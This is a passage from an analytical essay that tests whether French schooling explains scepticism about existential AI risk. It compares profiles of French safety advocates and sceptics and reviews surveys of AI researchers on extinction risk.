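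Siméon Campos took a similar route. He worked for a year at a language-model start-up in 2021 and co-founded EffiSciences, a French non-profit that has trained hundreds of French students in AI safety, according to the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that made him a fellow in 2024. He then founded SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk and helps write technical standards. His schooling is less well documented than Segerie's, so he is a weaker test of the schooling explanation.

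Maxime Fournes worked in industry as a machine learning engineer until the rapid progress that followed GPT-3.5's release in 2022. He later directed Pause IA, the French branch of a movement that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* announced his promotion to head the international organisation. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Fournes told supporters to do nothing for a few days except contact journalists and politicians, protest and speak out. He described his state of mind as "Hopeful, stressed, terrified, ecstatic", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a cool Cartesian temperament. But his schooling is also poorly documented.

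Pause IA called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026 to demand an international treaty. According to Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, the route would run from the American embassy to the Chinese one. It presents the race as something two great powers are doing to everyone else, a view de Gaulle might have shared and one close to the outlook Pouget used to explain French indifference. People alarmed about AI can evidently draw on the same political tradition.

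### How they came to worry, and who pays

All three had worked in AI businesses before they took up safety full-time. Segerie, for example, was chief technology officer of a start-up that built a search engine for scientific literature. Like Hinton, who spent years at Google, they became worried about AI despite their commercial work.

They also had help from abroad. Segerie was a teaching assistant on safety courses in Berkeley and London, and Fournes posts on the English-language forum LessWrong. This fits both the institutional explanation, in which concern spreads through professional networks, and a milder cultural explanation, in which French people start out sceptical until contact with English-speaking safety circles changes their minds. To tell these apart, we would need to know what Segerie and the others thought before they met anyone from those circles. Their concern may also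 have come before the contact, since people who are already worried are more likely to apply for a course in Berkeley.

Their funding is small and comes from varied sources. The European Commission partly funds ML4Good. CeSIA, which EffiSciences set up in May 2024, has appealed for donations on the American crowdfunding site Manifund. One would-be donor there complained that the appeal had been hard to find and had closed too quickly. PauseAI's supporters offered €21,000 in matched donations when Fournes took over. PauseAI tells donors it is "one of the highest value-for-money contributions available" to anyone who wants to reduce the risk from AI.

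These sums make it hard to believe that the three became alarmed for the money. An engineer with Segerie's training could probably earn much more at Mistral. But donors do affect how many counterexamples we can find, because without grants and gifts, someone just as worried might be writing software for a bank, and nobody would cite them.

CeSIA's experience is also a rough test of the claim that French officials were sceptical in 2024 because barely anybody had tried to persuade them. Segerie says that he has since spoken twice at the French Senate, once in front of the AI minister, and that the final report on the consultation for the Paris summit cited CeSIA 11 times. The summit's agenda still left out loss of control. This suggests officials were willing to listen, as that explanation implies, but that hearing from CeSIA changed little. CeSIA has a team of seven and had existed for only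 nine months, so it may need more time.

### Warnings about other dangers

Lê Nguyên Hoang looks like an ideal test of whether French schooling makes people sceptical about AI risk and Montréal makes them worried, because he studied in both places. Télécom Paris, where he became an assistant professor in 2026, records that he graduated from the École polytechnique in France and then took a doctorate at Polytechnique Montréal. He later worked at MIT and at EPFL in Lausanne.

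Hoang's subject is different, though. He ran a podcast on AI safety called *Robustly Beneficial*, a name that recalls the open letter that Bengio and LeCun both signed in 2015. With the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi, he also wrote a book on AI ethics, *Le fabuleux chantier*, according to AMLD, a Swiss machine learning conference. Much of his research is about how malicious people could feed bad data to recommendation systems, the algorithms that choose what people watch and read. He co-founded Tournesol, a non-profit whose system recommends videos based on users' judgements. Someone can worry about these problems whether they put the chance of extinction near zero or very high. Hoang is clearly concerned about AI, but he should not be counted as concerned about existential risk without a statement from him to that effect.

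He did not get his interest in safety from Bengio's circle either. He did his doctorate in applied mathematics at a research centre that specialises in decision-making, and he was at MIT by 2015, when Bengio was not yet alarmed about AI risk.

Remarks by Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne Université, need to be interpreted with the same care. On 4 December 2026 she warned on the French Senate's television channel that without guardrails "we are heading for major risks". Jourdin (2026), in *Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs*, introduced the programme by asking whether AI could escape its creators. That was the broadcaster's question, and "major risks" can mean many things, so her warning may not have been about loss of control. The programme does show that a French parliamentary channel now treats loss of control as a normal interview topic.

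### French sceptics abroad

François Chollet is the best-known French-trained sceptic in America after LeCun. He earned an engineering degree in Paris, joined Google in 2015 and created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks. He left Google in 2024 and co-founded an AI company, Ndea. In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued against the idea that an AI able to improve itself would quickly become far more intelligent than humans.

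He argues first that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so there is no all-purpose quantity that a machine could keep increasing. His second point is that most of what people can do comes from tools and culture rather than from individual brains, which is why people with exceptionally high IQs seldom achieve extraordinary things. Third, he argues that science already improves itself by producing better instruments and methods, yet advances at a roughly steady pace because each discovery is harder than the last.

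The first step resembles Jocelyn Maclure's argument in Montréal that thinking depends on a body. But the American economist Robin Hanson had argued against a sudden takeover by one self-improving machine as early as 2008, so this kind of scepticism need not reflect a French habit of mind. Chollet's argument is also about how fast AI will improve. If he is right, AI will not leap ahead in a week, but people could still lose control gradually, over several decades, as David Krueger and his co-authors fear.

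Luc Julia also made most of his career in California, where he helped develop the technology behind Apple's assistant Siri. He was educated in France, and in 2019, while working for Samsung, he published a book whose title means "Artificial intelligence does not exist". If the residence explanation is right, French people should become less sceptical after moving to America. LeCun, Chollet and Julia evidently remained sceptical, although nobody measured how sceptical they were before they left.

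French sceptics disagree about who gains from warnings about AI risk. In June 2026 Mensch accused his American competitors of "fear marketing" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop others catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). Four months later LeCun called warnings of extinction terrible marketing that hurt the industry. Both could be right if the warnings harm the whole industry but harm small companies more. Still, the two men seem more likely to have reasoned separately as businessmen than to have learned a shared doctrine at school.

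The best example for the cultural explanation is Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne Université who, unlike Mensch and LeCun, does not run an AI company. His 2017 book *Le mythe de la singularité* makes the argument that the secularism explanation predicts. It compares belief in a coming superintelligence to gnosticism, an ancient religious movement, and accuses technology companies of creating the problem they offer to solve.

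People trained in France can also become alarmed about AI and leave the country. Adam Shimi earned a doctorate in computer science in Toulouse and went to work for Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London. By contrast, Guillaume Verdon, a physicist from Québec who studied at McGill and worked for Google, is one of the most enthusiastic opponents of such worries. He helped to start "effective accelerationism", a movement whose supporters want AI to advance as fast as possible.

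### The cases side by side

The table lists the two Bengios, LeCun and the others whose views or careers are relevant to the question. "Concerned" and "sceptical" refer only to existential risk.

| Person | Upbringing and education | Main employers or organisations | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | France until about 12, then Montréal | Université de Montréal, Mila, LawZero | Concerned |
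| Samy Bengio | France until about 11, then Montréal | Google, Apple | Unknown |
| Yann LeCun | France | Meta, AMI Labs | Sceptical |
| Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | France | CeSIA | Concerned |
| Siméon Campos | French, schooling little documented | SaferAI | Concerned |
| Maxime Fournes | French, schooling little documented | PauseAI | Concerned |
| Adam Shimi | France | Conjecture | Concerned |
| Lê Nguyên Hoang | France, then a doctorate in Montréal | EPFL, Télécom Paris | Worried about other harms; unclear on extinction |
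| François Chollet | France | Google, Ndea | Sceptical |
| Luc Julia | France | Samsung, Renault | Sceptical |
| Arthur Mensch | France | DeepMind, Mistral | Sceptical |
| Jean-Gabriel Ganascia | France | Sorbonne Université | Sceptical |
| Guillaume Verdon | Québec | Google, Extropic | Sceptical |

Where these people grew up hardly predicts their views on AI risk. If we leave out the Bengios and Verdon, who did not grow up wholly in France, and Hoang, whose view is unclear, four of the remaining nine are concerned and five are sceptical. Their employers are a much better predictor. All five people who made their careers in technology companies and have a known view are sceptical, and all five concerned people work for organisations that exist to make AI safer. Ganascia, a sceptical professor, is the only exception.

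The division by employer mostly reflects how one finds people on each side. Anyone looking for worried French people will search the staff lists of safety organisations, which rarely hire people who aren't worried. Prominent sceptics tend to be company founders or people who have published a book. A worried engineer at Mistral or a sceptical lecturer in Lyon would break the pattern, but neither has much reason to speak publicly. Some of ML4Good's former participants at Mistral may be such engineers.

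The count of four against five is even weaker evidence. Adding the rest of CeSIA's team would put the concerned in the majority, and adding Mistral's founders would probably reverse that. Segerie and Campos both come from EffiSciences, so they are closer to one case than two. The examples of concerned people do refute the strong claim that a French education makes someone unable to take extinction seriously. To find out whether it makes concern less common, we need to choose a sample without knowing people's views in advance.

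### Surveys of AI researchers

Large surveys of researchers come closest to such a sample. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out one of the first, asking four groups how likely human-level AI was to result in an existential catastrophe. One of the groups was national, though Greek rather than French.

| Group | Replies | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
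| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |

The Greek respondents were the least worried, but their answers were close to those of the most-cited authors, who came from several countries. Attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence stood out more. Professional circles therefore seem to have mattered more than nationality, although only one Greek member in ten replied and people may choose conferences that suit their existing views.

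In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of 1,634 replied. They grouped some answers by the region where respondents had taken their first degree, which is the comparison needed to test the schooling explanation. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a median of 30 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the medians were 28 and 76 years.

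This is better evidence for some effect of national background than anything in the French debate. However, it concerns when people expect powerful AI, and someone who expects it soon may still think it safe. The published regional comparison also groups France with the rest of Europe.

Grace and a different group of colleagues ran a much larger survey in late 2023. About 15% of the researchers they reached responded, 2,778 in all. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5%. The median rose to 10% when the question mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A French scientist who calls the risk negligible therefore disagrees with a large part of the profession, but so do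 many scientists elsewhere.

Even this survey is too small to isolate France. About 1,320 people answered the most common version of the extinction question. If 3% of them had studied in France, which is a guess, that would be about 40 people. The share of those 40 who gave a probability of at least 10% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, before allowing for the many people who did not reply to the survey. If that share were 45% among all respondents and 35% among those who had studied in France, the difference might still be chance. Splitting the 40 into people at companies and people at universities would leave groups too small to compare.

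The next large survey of AI researchers could usefully ask how well they know the arguments about AI risk. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, reported in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument about instrumental goals that Bengio and Hinton make. The least worried experts also tended to know least about such ideas, perhaps because the ideas are persuasive or because only worried people bother to learn them. If French researchers turned out to be more sceptical than others, but no more so than foreign colleagues who knew the arguments equally well, what they had read and whom they had met would explain the difference. A French education would matter only if it had kept them from encountering the arguments.
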